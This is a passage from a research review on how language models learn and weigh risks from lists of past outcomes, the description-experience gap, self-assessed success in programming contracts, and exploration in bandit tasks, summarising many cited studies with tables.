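for every possible outcome z and every k. Their example is a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company could ask a model to predict patient 51 directly, or let it first invent results for other patients and then make the prediction. The invented results contain no new information, so averaged over many runs, they should leave the forecast unchanged.

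Falck and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After seeing 50 coin flips, the models generated either 25 or 100 more. The short continuations mostly stayed within the range expected under Bayesian inference, except for GPT-4's with some coins, while the long ones left it more often. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a list of invented patients with symptoms and diagnoses. In a further test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly than it should have as the list grew. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

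This is good evidence against exact Bayesian inference but little evidence about recency weighting, because the discounted update passes the martingale test. Suppose the current estimate is p = α/(α + β) and the next flip is heads with probability p. The expected new α is γα + p, and the new total weight is γ(α + β) + 1. Their ratio is p, so the estimate doesn't drift on average for any γ. But the discounted update's predictions depend on order whenever γ is below 1. A model could therefore pass the martingale test and still place most of its weight on the last few outcomes. Conversely, *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a model can ignore the order of its context and still not be exchangeable, because it may fail the martingale test.

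In a later paper, *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) questioned how much the violations matter. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in context. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five answers drawn in separate conversations removed most of the drift. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The model was also conditioning on its own answers rather than real outcomes, so the result is only loosely connected to estimating a risk.

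Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order changes the predictions and examine how much this increases log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the outcome that occurred. The expected extra loss compared with a Bayesian predictor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They show that the average extra loss from using a single ordering equals the extra loss from averaging the predictions over all orderings, plus an amount that is zero only if order makes no difference.

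After 256 outcomes of a two-outcome process, the total error was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.011 for Qwen 2.5 14B. Their average total variation distances from the Bayesian prediction were about 0.04 and 0.03. If discounting older flips caused all of this error, the models would be averaging over roughly 32 and 52 flips. That is far more than the one or two flips implied by the lowest fitted values of γ, but far fewer than the 256 available.

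An error of 0.020 bits is small for predicting the next flip of an ordinary coin, but it can matter when a rare outcome brings a large loss. A reader who puts the chance of the 200-unit loss at 0.1% instead of 1% also scores only 0.020 bits per outcome worse, yet values the action at +0.80 per try when it really loses 1.01 on average. The reported scores could not have revealed such an error, because Chlon and colleagues mixed a small uniform probability into every prediction to keep the scoring loss finite. Neither outcome's predicted probability could then fall below 0.5%, which is almost exactly where this action breaks even.

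## Do models choose differently when a risk is shown as a history instead of stated?

Conversational models from 2025 chose much worse from a history of payoffs than from stated probabilities, while the choices of the best reasoning models of that year barely changed. A model's description–history gap is the difference between its choices in the two formats. This gap is not a reliable measure of how badly a model estimates risk from a list, because the model's choices also depend on its attitude to risk and on randomness, and the histories in these experiments contain sampling error.

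### The gap in people

Psychologists call this effect in people the description–experience gap. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested 100 students on choices between two gambles. Half read the payoffs and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons, and each click on a button drew one payoff from its gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

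One problem offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the sure loss is slightly better. Among students who read the probabilities, 64% chose the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who clicked to see sample outcomes. Over six such problems, the share choosing the better option differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who read the probabilities chose as if rare events were more likely than they are, while those who clicked chose as if rare events were less likely than they are.

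The students who clicked often drew too few payoffs to learn how likely the rare ones were. The median student drew 15 payoffs, about seven from each gamble, and seven draws miss a 10% event 48% of the time. When the rare payoff was bad, students who had seen it less often than its probability implied chose the gamble containing it 92% of the time, while the other students chose that gamble 50% of the time. Recent draws also mattered more than earlier ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices, and those in the first half predicted 59%.

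Sampling error therefore explains a large part of the human gap, as Fox and Hadar argued. Later experiments removed this error by having people turn over every card in a deck, so that the observed frequencies equaled the true ones. The gap then became small and often statistically indistinguishable from zero. The remaining gap seems to depend largely on memory. When a record of the cards stays on the screen, people weight probabilities almost exactly as they do when the probabilities are stated, and they still give rare events too much weight.

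A language model given a list of payoffs has the whole record but did not draw the payoffs itself. *Sample decisions with description and experience* (Klingebiel and Zhu, 2022) compared three groups of people. The first drew payoffs, the second, like the model, read the records of those draws, and the third read probabilities equal to the frequencies in the records. About a third of the total gap in choices between the first and third groups appeared between the second and third, although neither of those two had drawn anything.

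They also described the choices with prospect theory, the standard account of how people choose between stated risks. It replaces each probability p with a decision weight,

w(p) = pᵍ / (pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ)^(1/g).

At g = 1, the weight equals the probability. Small probabilities get too much weight when g is below 1 and too little when it is above 1. The fitted values were 0.78 for stated probabilities, 0.94 for records and 1.22 for people's own draws, so a 10% chance was weighted like 15%, 11% and 6%, respectively. The uncertainty ranges overlap a lot, but the order of the values is what we would expect if the gap had two causes.

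Klingebiel and Zhu argue that it is reasonable to choose somewhat differently when shown a record than when told a probability. Suppose a new product succeeded in one of five launches, a success is worth 12 units, and the alternative is a sure 2 units. Launching is better on average if the success rate is above 16.7%. Under a uniform prior, the record leaves a 26% chance that the true rate is below that threshold, while a stated rate of 20% leaves no such chance. Someone who cares only about the average would launch in both cases, since the mean estimate from the record is 2/7, or 29%, which is also above the threshold. Someone more cautious has a reason to hesitate only when shown the record. The same applies to a language model, so it is not necessarily making a mistake if it chooses differently between the two formats.

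### Twenty models and three pairs of options

The broadest comparison for language models comes from Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They tested 20 models and 360 people. The models include GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two DeepSeek models, along with 13 versions of the open Qwen and Olmo models. Every question came from one of three pairs of options:

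| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 with probability 0.33, otherwise 0 | 96 with probability 0.34, otherwise 0 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 2 | 5,000 with probability 0.80, otherwise 0 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 7 with probability 0.10, otherwise 0 | 4 with probability 0.20, otherwise 0 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version with losses in place of gains. For the histories, Ge and colleagues drew 20 or 100 payoffs at random from each option's true distribution, and repeated this four times for each length. They also varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice. This gave 324 questions per model, and they asked each question ten times.

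They scored each model by the correlation, across questions, between how often it picked an option and whether that option had the higher expected payoff. With stated probabilities and histories pooled, the three frontier reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored 0.86 to 1, and the four conversational models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5) scored below 0.5. People scored only 0.14, probably because the pairs resemble classic problems that psychologists designed to show how people depart from maximising expected payoff.

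All the frontier models were closer to the maximiser when they read probabilities than when they read histories. The difference was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek R1, somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Most of the open models also had large gaps, even those trained to reason, although the gaps were smaller for the 30- and 32-billion-parameter models than for the 7-billion ones. People, by contrast, were closer to the maximiser when they saw histories.

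A second measure shows what the change consisted of. Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory in which the chance of choosing A over B is

1/(1 + e^(−bd)),

where d is how much more A is worth to the chooser and b is its decisiveness. Suppose the better option is ahead by 2% of the largest payoff. A chooser with b = 200 picks it 98% of the time, and one with b = 10 picks it 55% of the time, which is close to tossing a coin. The fit restricted b to between 0.01 and 1,000:

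| Chooser | Stated, gains | Stated, losses | History, gains | History, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 802 | 460 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 832 | 711 | 1,000 | 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 815 | 857 | 147 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 244 | 4.8 | 23 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 181 | 149 | 11 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 42 | 2.6 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39 |
| People | 96 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 |

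For gains, all four conversational models were far less decisive when they saw a history instead of a stated risk. GPT-4.1's reversal between gains and losses suggests that individual values are unreliable. But overall, the models seem more likely to have failed to work out which option was better than to have consistently misjudged a particular risk.

### Sampling error in the histories

Ge and colleagues illustrate the two formats with a stated 70% chance of winning $100 and a history in which 15 of 20 payoffs are $100. In that history, $100 came up 75% of the time, so the two examples differ in probability by five percentage points as well as in format.

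These options are so close that such differences often change which one looks better. In pair 1, the worse option has the higher average in about 46% of histories of 20 payoffs and 47% of histories of 100. The figures are about 41% and 34% for pair 3, but only 9% and under 1% for pair 2. A model that averaged every history perfectly would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.4 with a maximiser that knew the true probabilities. The correlations for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek R1 stayed far above that, so the maximiser used as the benchmark almost certainly based its choices on the payoffs in each history. If so, the benchmark already allows for sampling error.

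Sampling error still affects the comparison, because it widens the difference between the two options' averages and so makes the choices easier. The stated averages in pair 1 differ by 0.36, whereas the averages of two histories of 20 payoffs typically differ by about 12. In pair 3 the difference grows from 0.1 to about 0.5. A model that averaged well should have found the better option more easily in the histories. The conversational models did worse with them, so they are probably worse at using lists than the drop in their performance suggests. The easier choices may also explain why people improved.

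Rare events that are missing from the history are the main cause of the gap in humans, but they matter much less here. The rarest payoff has a probability of 10%, so it is absent from 12% of histories with 20 outcomes and from almost none with 100.

The frontier conversational models came closer to the maximiser with 100 payoffs than with 20. This is mildly surprising because counting errors grow with length, especially since longer histories also bring the two averages closer together. At these lengths, there is no sign yet of longer lists making decisions worse.

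The experiment didn't also test the models on a summary of each history, such as "15 payoffs of $100 and 5 of $0", so it can't isolate errors in reading the histories. The prompts also describe the options only as "histories of past payoffs", without specifying whether the risk is constant.

### Mathematical reasoning training

Ge and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups of models mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. Their best evidence comes from open models that exist in both a conversational and a reasoning version. These are the fitted values of decisiveness for gains:

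| Model family | Stated, conversational | Stated, reasoning | History, conversational | History, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56 | 726 | 17 | 668 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 215 | 1,000 | 4.8 | 1,000 |

With stated probabilities, the reasoning version in every pair was much more decisive than its counterpart. With histories, this was also true of Qwen3 and Olmo 3, but the mathematical version of Qwen 2.5 remained close to random. But some of the open reasoning models must have chosen the worse option quite consistently when given histories, since their choices moved well away from the maximiser's.

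It is less clear which part of the training matters. Developers usually train a model on worked examples, then on preferences between answers, and finally by rewarding correct solutions. Ge and colleagues saw no systematic effect of the last two stages and suspect that the first one matters. Their results for histories only partly fit this, because the decisiveness of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model rose from 22 after the first stage to 1,000 after the second.

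The paired results also confound training with room to reason. A reasoning model works through the problem before it answers, while the prompts required every model to respond with "A" or "B", in some versions followed by an explanation. An explanation written after the choice can't improve it. Requesting one sentence of explanation did bring most models closer to the maximiser, but requesting a mathematical explanation often helped less. So the paired results show that models trained to reason, and given room to do it, choose better, but not that the training improved how they read the list itself. In the coin-flip experiments, written reasoning nearly removed recency weighting, which suggests that the room to reason accounts for much of the improvement.

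### Following the last outcome

Repeated choices show how a model reacts to each new payoff. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose 100 times between the same two options. After each choice, the model saw what both options had paid, so it did not have to try an option to learn about it. In the "chat" format, the earlier rounds were the earlier messages of the conversation. In the other format, every prompt also listed the full record. Each model completed 40 runs per task in each format, and 110 people took part for comparison.

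In the rare-loss task, the safe option always paid 0 and the risky one paid +1 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, an average of −0.1. The rare-gain task reversed the signs, so the risky option paid +0.1 on average. The last two columns below show how closely choices matched two simple rules across all four tasks in the study. One rule is to pick whichever option paid more in the last round, and the other is to pick the option with the higher average so far.

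| Chooser | Risky choices, rare loss | Risky choices, rare gain | Match with last outcome | Match with running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full record | 74% | 16% | 84% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85% | 14% | 91% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini, full record | 90% | 33% | 82% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82% | 49% | 78% | 51% |
| People | 71% | 28% | 67% | 65% |

Both models usually took the risky option when its rare outcome was a large loss, and more often than not avoided it when its rare outcome was a large gain. They appear to neglect rare events, in most cases more than people do.

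The last-outcome rule produces this pattern without any estimate of how likely the rare event is. The risky option paid more than the safe one in 90% of rounds in the rare-loss task and 10% in the rare-gain task, so choosing whichever option paid more in the last round means taking the risky one 90% and 10% of the time. The round-by-round choices fit this account. Right after a loss of 10, the models rarely took the risky option, but one round later they chose it about as often as before. Averaged over 100 rounds, this brief reaction looks like steady neglect of the rare loss.

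This rule corresponds to γ = 0 in the discounted update. Following it in the running example would mean accepting the action 99% of the time and refusing only once after each loss.

Sampling error alone can't explain why the models took the risky option in 74 to 90% of rounds of the rare-loss task. After 100 rounds, the option's observed average is still positive 45% of the time, so even a chooser with a perfect record of the outcomes would often prefer it, but not as often as the models did.

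The clearest evidence comes from another task, in which only one option paid in each round, either 6 from the first or 9 from the second, with equal chances. The second was therefore better on average. In the chat format, both models matched the last-outcome rule in 100% of choices, after rounding, and so picked the better option only about half the time. Showing the full record raised Gemini's share of better choices slightly, to 61%, but left GPT-4o mini's at 53%.

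One result has a different explanation. In the chat format, GPT-4o mini took the risky option in 49% of the rare-gain rounds, and its choices matched the last-outcome rule only 56% of the time. They matched another rule 92% of the time, which is to stay after a positive payoff and switch otherwise. A chooser following this rule always switches after the safe option, which pays 0, and usually switches after the risky option, which usually pays −1. It therefore takes the risky option about 53% of the time, whatever chance of a gain it infers.

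People's sensitivity to a rare payoff was lowest three rounds after it occurred, then rose for about ten more rounds, as if they expected it to return. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to people looking for patterns in the sequence. The models showed nothing similar. People and models can therefore have similar average choice rates for different reasons.

### Do models give rare events too much weight or too little?

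The weights that Ge and colleagues fitted to choices from histories seem to contradict the neglect of rare events. For three of the four frontier conversational models, g was clearly below 1, which means that small probabilities counted for too much. But a second version of prospect theory, fitted to the same choices, gives quite different answers. The table converts both sets of values into the weight that a 10% chance receives:

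| Model | g, main fit | Weight of a 10% chance | g, alternative fit | Weight of a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.98 | 10% | 2.10 | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.72 | 16% | 2.51 | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.82 | 14% | 0.67 | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 16% | 0.64 | 18% |

DeepSeek Chat appears to overweight a 10% chance in one column and almost ignore it in the other, although both columns are fitted to the same choices. Ge and colleagues prefer the main fit because the alternative can't separate loss aversion from decisiveness when all the payoffs are losses. That is a good reason, but the alternative matched the choices somewhat better for all four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 are the only models that overweight small probabilities under both fits.

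A fit can match the choices perfectly without determining the weights. For GPT-5.1 with stated probabilities, the main fit gives g = 0.81, which is outside its own reported 95% range of 1.14 to 1.22. This is because GPT-5.1 chose almost without randomness, so its answers show which option it preferred in each pair but not by how much. Many combinations of weights and risk attitudes therefore explain the answers equally well. Ge and colleagues advise caution with individual parameters.

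The evidence for apparent neglect is stronger, at least for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, because it comes from how choices changed between rounds and doesn't depend on fitted weights. It may not carry over to a single choice between two finished histories, since a model that chooses repeatedly also has its own earlier choices in context. The two studies have no model in common, so both findings could be correct for the models tested. Neither study used an event rarer than 10%.

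### Why a choice does not reveal an estimate

In the rare-loss task, the true chance of a loss is 10%, and the risky option breaks even at 9.1%. A risk-neutral chooser takes the risky option every time whether it puts the chance at 9% or at 1%, so choice rates alone can't distinguish a slight underestimate from near-total neglect.

Risk attitudes affect choices even when the probabilities are stated. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a stated 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the gamble and a sure amount of about 7.6 tokens, although the gamble is worth 10 on average. An experimenter who saw this result without knowing the stated probability, and assumed that GPT-4.1 cared only about the average, would conclude that it put the chance of winning at 38%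 instead of 50%.

This problem is smaller in some newer models. GPT-5.1 was indifferent at 9.3 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as risk-neutral. Rewording the question or reordering the options hardly changed the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and changing the layout of the questions moved its indifference point by up to 1.5 tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more risk-averse and often refused to choose. A model's choices are a better guide to its estimates when it is stable and risk-neutral. But all these gambles had even odds, so they don't show how these models treat a small chance of a large loss.

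Randomness and the order of options also make choices harder to interpret. The conversational models tested by Ge and colleagues often changed their choice when the two options swapped places. If a model tends to pick whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders pulls its choice rate towards 50%. For a rare gamble, a rate of 50% can look like a strong preference for long shots, whether the model has a good estimate of the probability or none at all. Asking for the probability as well as the choice, after the same history, would make it much easier to tell whether the model has a good estimate.

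### Newer models

No one has directly replicated either of the main experiments on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest test of how such models react to a single recent outcome is *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026). Eleven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had to choose between two tools for a recurring task. The prompt included a log with the number of successes for each tool over its last 180 to 365 runs, along with the result of the previous run. The better tool had succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the worse one 50 to 70%.

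When the better tool had just failed by chance, and the prompt otherwise contained only an irrelevant note, the models switched to the worse tool in 0.4% of cases. These models behaved very differently from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but their task was also easier. They had counts rather than a list, one tool was much better than the other, and the best choice didn't depend on the last result.

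The last outcome had more influence when a model had first written a lesson about it. The average model chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when the prompt included its own lesson from the failed run. The effect was concentrated in six of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and was small in the Claude and GPT models. It was also about 4 percentage points instead of 18 when the log included a statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, a model could reasonably take a recent failure as a sign that the tool had broken.

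Some models from the same period as GPT-4o mini also did better than that experiment suggests. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a card game with occasional penalties. All five outscored people, and their choices reflected accumulated results more than people's did. But between two equally good decks, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred the one with rarer but larger penalties. We can't tell from their choices whether they underestimated the rare penalty or just disliked frequent ones.

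## How well do agents learn risks from the results of their own actions?

In a December 2025 experiment, models estimated their own chance of failing at a task. All of them stayed overconfident after repeated failures, although some learned to take fewer risks. In simpler games, recent reasoning models interpret their results well but are worse at choosing which results to collect. None of these experiments focuses on losses that occur as rarely as 1% of the time.

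### When choices decide what the agent sees

An agent usually sees only the result of the action it took. If an action turns out badly at first, the agent may stop taking it and so learn nothing more about its risks. A model that reads a fixed list of outcomes doesn't have this problem, because its choices don't affect what it sees. Even in the repeated choices of *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, the models saw the outcomes of both options.

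Suppose an action gains 1 unit with probability 0.9 and loses 5 with probability 0.1, for a mean of +0.4, and the alternative always yields 0. An agent tries the action and repeats it as long as its average result so far is above zero. A loss in any of the first six tries brings the total to zero or below, so 47% of agents quit by then. With unlimited tries, 40% of agents would never quit. (When the only possible gain is 1 unit and losses are whole numbers, this share equals the action's mean.) The other 60% would abandon the better action even though they calculated the average of their results correctly.

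An agent that underestimates an action and stops taking it can't discover its mistake, because its average for the action no longer changes. If it overestimates the action, it keeps acting, and the results eventually correct the estimate. In the running example, where the action has a 1% chance of losing 200 units, the action looks good until the first loss. The agent learns the truth only by losing 200 units, after 99 gains on average.

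If the loss also ends the run, an agent can't learn from it. Imagine 1,000 agents that each take this action up to 100 times and stop at the first loss. About 366 of them are still running at the end, and each has seen 100 gains and no losses. The risk is easy to estimate by pooling all 1,000 agents' records, which contain about 634 losses in 63,400 actions, the correct rate of 1%.

### Nine contracts in a row

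In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied a risk that depends on the agent's own ability. Each model acted as a contractor and received nine offers of Python programming work, one after another. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It wrote the program and learned the result only if it accepted, and that result stayed in the prompt.

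The tasks came from a pool of 271 that every model had solved in advance and a pool of 193 that every model had failed. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and received a slightly adjusted set. Barkan and colleagues built all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so half the contracts at each position were winnable. A model that accepted every contract, or none, would earn zero on average, while a model with perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract.

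Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to roughly half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate or its confidence, and its profit stayed near zero. Among the Llama, GPT and Claude models tested, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 stood out for their gains in profit. Newer or larger models were not always better, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

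The models' stated confidence changed much less than their behaviour. Many of the larger models accepted far fewer contracts by the end, but their average stated chance of success fell only a little, and every model's average was still above 50% at the ninth contract. There were at most eight earlier results, so counting them can't be the difficulty.

A slow change in confidence can be reasonable if the prior is strong. If a model starts at 90% confidence and gives that prior the weight of ten earlier tasks, four successes and four failures lower its confidence to 13/18, or 72%. But the prior was too optimistic. In a separate test on 1,140 tasks, every model overestimated how many it would solve. A model's record in the contract game can also mislead it, because a model that picks its contracts well succeeds on more than half of those it accepts.

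### Higher profit from the same discrimination

Let h be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and f the share of unsolvable ones. With equal numbers of each, the average profit per contract offered is

½ × (h − f) dollars.

Barkan and colleagues used a score called AUROC to measure how well the stated chances of success separate solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen solvable task gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolvable one, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average and perfect separation scores 1. The score depends only on how the estimates rank the tasks, so subtracting 20 points from every estimate leaves it unchanged.

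Profit, by contrast, depends on where the model draws the line between accepting and declining. As an illustration, suppose the AUROC is 0.70 and the estimates for the two kinds of task follow bell curves of equal width:

| Contracts accepted | Solvable ones accepted | Unsolvable ones accepted | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | $0.00 |
| 90% | 96% | 84% | $0.06 |
| 50% | 64% | 36% | $0.14 |

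Between the last two rows, profit more than doubles because more contracts are declined, with no improvement in the ranking. The successful models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve over the nine contracts, and most other models' scores rose only slightly. These models learned to be more careful in general, but they learned little about which tasks they would fail.

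### Were the decisions rational?

Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models' decisions followed from their stated estimates. They grouped the decisions by how much the model had earned so far and looked in each group for a cut-off above which the model accepted and below which it declined. The cut-offs predicted nearly all decisions. They conclude that the choices were approximately rational given the models' own estimates, and that overoptimistic estimates caused the poor results.

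The evidence for consistency is good, although the format helped, because each model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision. The evidence for rationality in a fuller sense is weaker. Barkan and colleagues also derived a utility function u for each model, which gives the value it places on each level of profit w. At the cut-off p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

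They found that utility always increased with profit, as it should for a rational chooser. But the equation can be rearranged to

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p)/p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1)),

which makes every step in utility a positive multiple of the step before. Any cut-offs strictly between 0 and 100% would therefore have passed this part of the test.

The same equation makes every model look risk-averse. A cut-off of 80%, for example, implies that the model weighs a lost dollar four times as heavily as a gained one. But if the tasks a model rates at 80% succeed only half the time, then 80% is the right cut-off for maximizing average profit. The apparent risk aversion could therefore come from the model correcting for its overconfidence when it chooses tasks but not when it states probabilities.

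The instructions may also have caused some of the caution. They told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, and that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. So it isn't clear how much of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's caution came from its results and how much from this advice.

Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning in the contract game because a reasoning model could have solved the task privately before stating its confidence. They allowed it in another experiment, in which models repaired software using up to 70 tool calls. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The reasoning models were no better calibrated than the others, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The models saw their own progress but not a series of final results, so this experiment doesn't show how reasoning would have changed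 the results of the contract game.

### Raw and summarised histories in bandit games

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options with unknown rewards. The agent has to balance exploiting the option that looks best against exploring the others to learn more about them. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave this task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B, all now outdated. In the main version, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the other four did so 40% of the time.

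The prompt either listed every past round or gave a summary, with the number of presses and the average reward for each button. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also varied whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore and whether it asked for written reasoning. They counted a run as a failure if the model never pressed the best button in the second half. These are some of GPT-4's results over 100 rounds, with ten runs per prompt, and those of three standard algorithms:

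| Chooser | Runs that failed | Rounds spent on the best average so far |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, raw history | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, raw history and hint | 70% | 59% |
| GPT-4, summary | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, summary, hint and reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| Greedy | 48% | 100% |
| Upper confidence bound | 2% | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% |

The greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best average payoff so far. The upper confidence bound method adds a bonus to the averages of options it has tried less often, and Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff rate for each option and picks the option with the highest draw.

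With the summary alone, GPT-4 chose almost exactly like the greedy algorithm and failed about as often. The summary seems to have removed the difficulty of finding the best average in a raw list, but it did nothing to encourage exploring the other buttons. Of all the model and prompt combinations, only GPT-4 with the summary, the hint and a repeated reminder to reason avoided both this failure and the opposite one, pressing every button about equally often.

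Krishnamurthy and colleagues isolated the effect of the summary in a longer experiment. They kept the hint and the reasoning, and ran a 200-round game 40 times with each kind of history. The failure rate was 12% with the raw history and 3% with the summary, or about five failed runs against one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 20% of the time. The median reward over the 200 rounds was higher with the raw history, at 0.65 against 0.54 on a scale where 1 is the expected reward for always pressing the best button. An agent that has stopped pressing the best button loses more reward the longer the game lasts, so the summary might still yield more reward in a longer game. But these results only weakly support the claim that agents need summaries to explore.

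In other experiments, older models also stopped exploring too soon. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 models favoured the best of the few actions they had tried and left the rest untested. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models that weren't told to explore often committed early to worse options. The options' names may matter too, since *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that associations with the names' meanings bias exploration.

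### Reading the results and choosing what to sample

Newer models have largely solved one part of the simple bandit task, which is identifying the best option from past results. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave models a complete, unsummarized history with the same number of results for each of five options, and asked which option had the highest average. GPT-5-mini was right every time, even when the averages were close. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to get worse as the history grew. These results fit the risky-choice experiments, in which the best reasoning models chose almost as well from histories as from stated probabilities.

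Language models still have trouble learning from harder histories. Harris and Slivkins also let the best option depend on changing circumstances, such as which objects were in a room, so comparing each option's average result was no longer enough to find it. A simple linear regression found the best action about 70% of the time, even though the true relationship wasn't linear, and clearly beat every model configuration they tried, including GPT-5.2. Real risks often depend on circumstances too. For example, an agent that has safely deleted files from test folders 100 times has learned little about the risk of deleting them from a live server.

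*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents interpret results separately from how well they choose what to sample. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time, and the other three showed red 50% of the time. The agent pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then named the biased one. Only the final answer counted, so no short-term reward distracted the agent from learning.

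The exact calculation is short. Each button starts with a probability of 25%. If button A shows red, its probability rises to

0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%,

and if it shows green, its probability falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 1.5), or about 6%. In this game, the best strategy is to keep pressing the most probable button available, which leads to the right answer in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the experiment succeeded about 61% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well.

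Guiomar and colleagues looked for the source of each agent's errors by calculating how often it would have been right if it had interpreted its own evidence perfectly. The agent's inference loss is the gap between that figure and its actual success rate, and it is close to what the earlier sections call reading error. Its sampling loss is the gap between that figure and the optimal strategy's success rate, which comes from pressing the wrong buttons.

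Extended reasoning cut inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but sampling loss by only 3.0, in the eight models tested both with and without it. Several reasoning models interpreted their evidence at least as well as people did, but every model had a higher sampling loss than people. Too little reasoning doesn't seem to explain the higher sampling loss, since the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning per sampling choice and only 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

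In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit when payoffs change. With reasoning enabled, models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families explored about as much as people did in a ten-round game with two fixed options. In a 300-round game with four options whose average payoffs drifted, people were better at returning to options they had become uncertain about. A real agent may therefore keep avoiding a tool that was unreliable last month, even after someone has repaired it.

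### Near-optimal play when penalties recur

Agents can learn well when penalties are survivable and occur often enough. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li and colleagues adapted the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game from psychology. The player chose from four decks, disguised as treasure chests, over 80 rounds. Two decks gave high rewards but had penalties large enough to lose points in the long run, while the other two gave smaller rewards but were better overall. The prompt listed every earlier choice with its reward and penalty.

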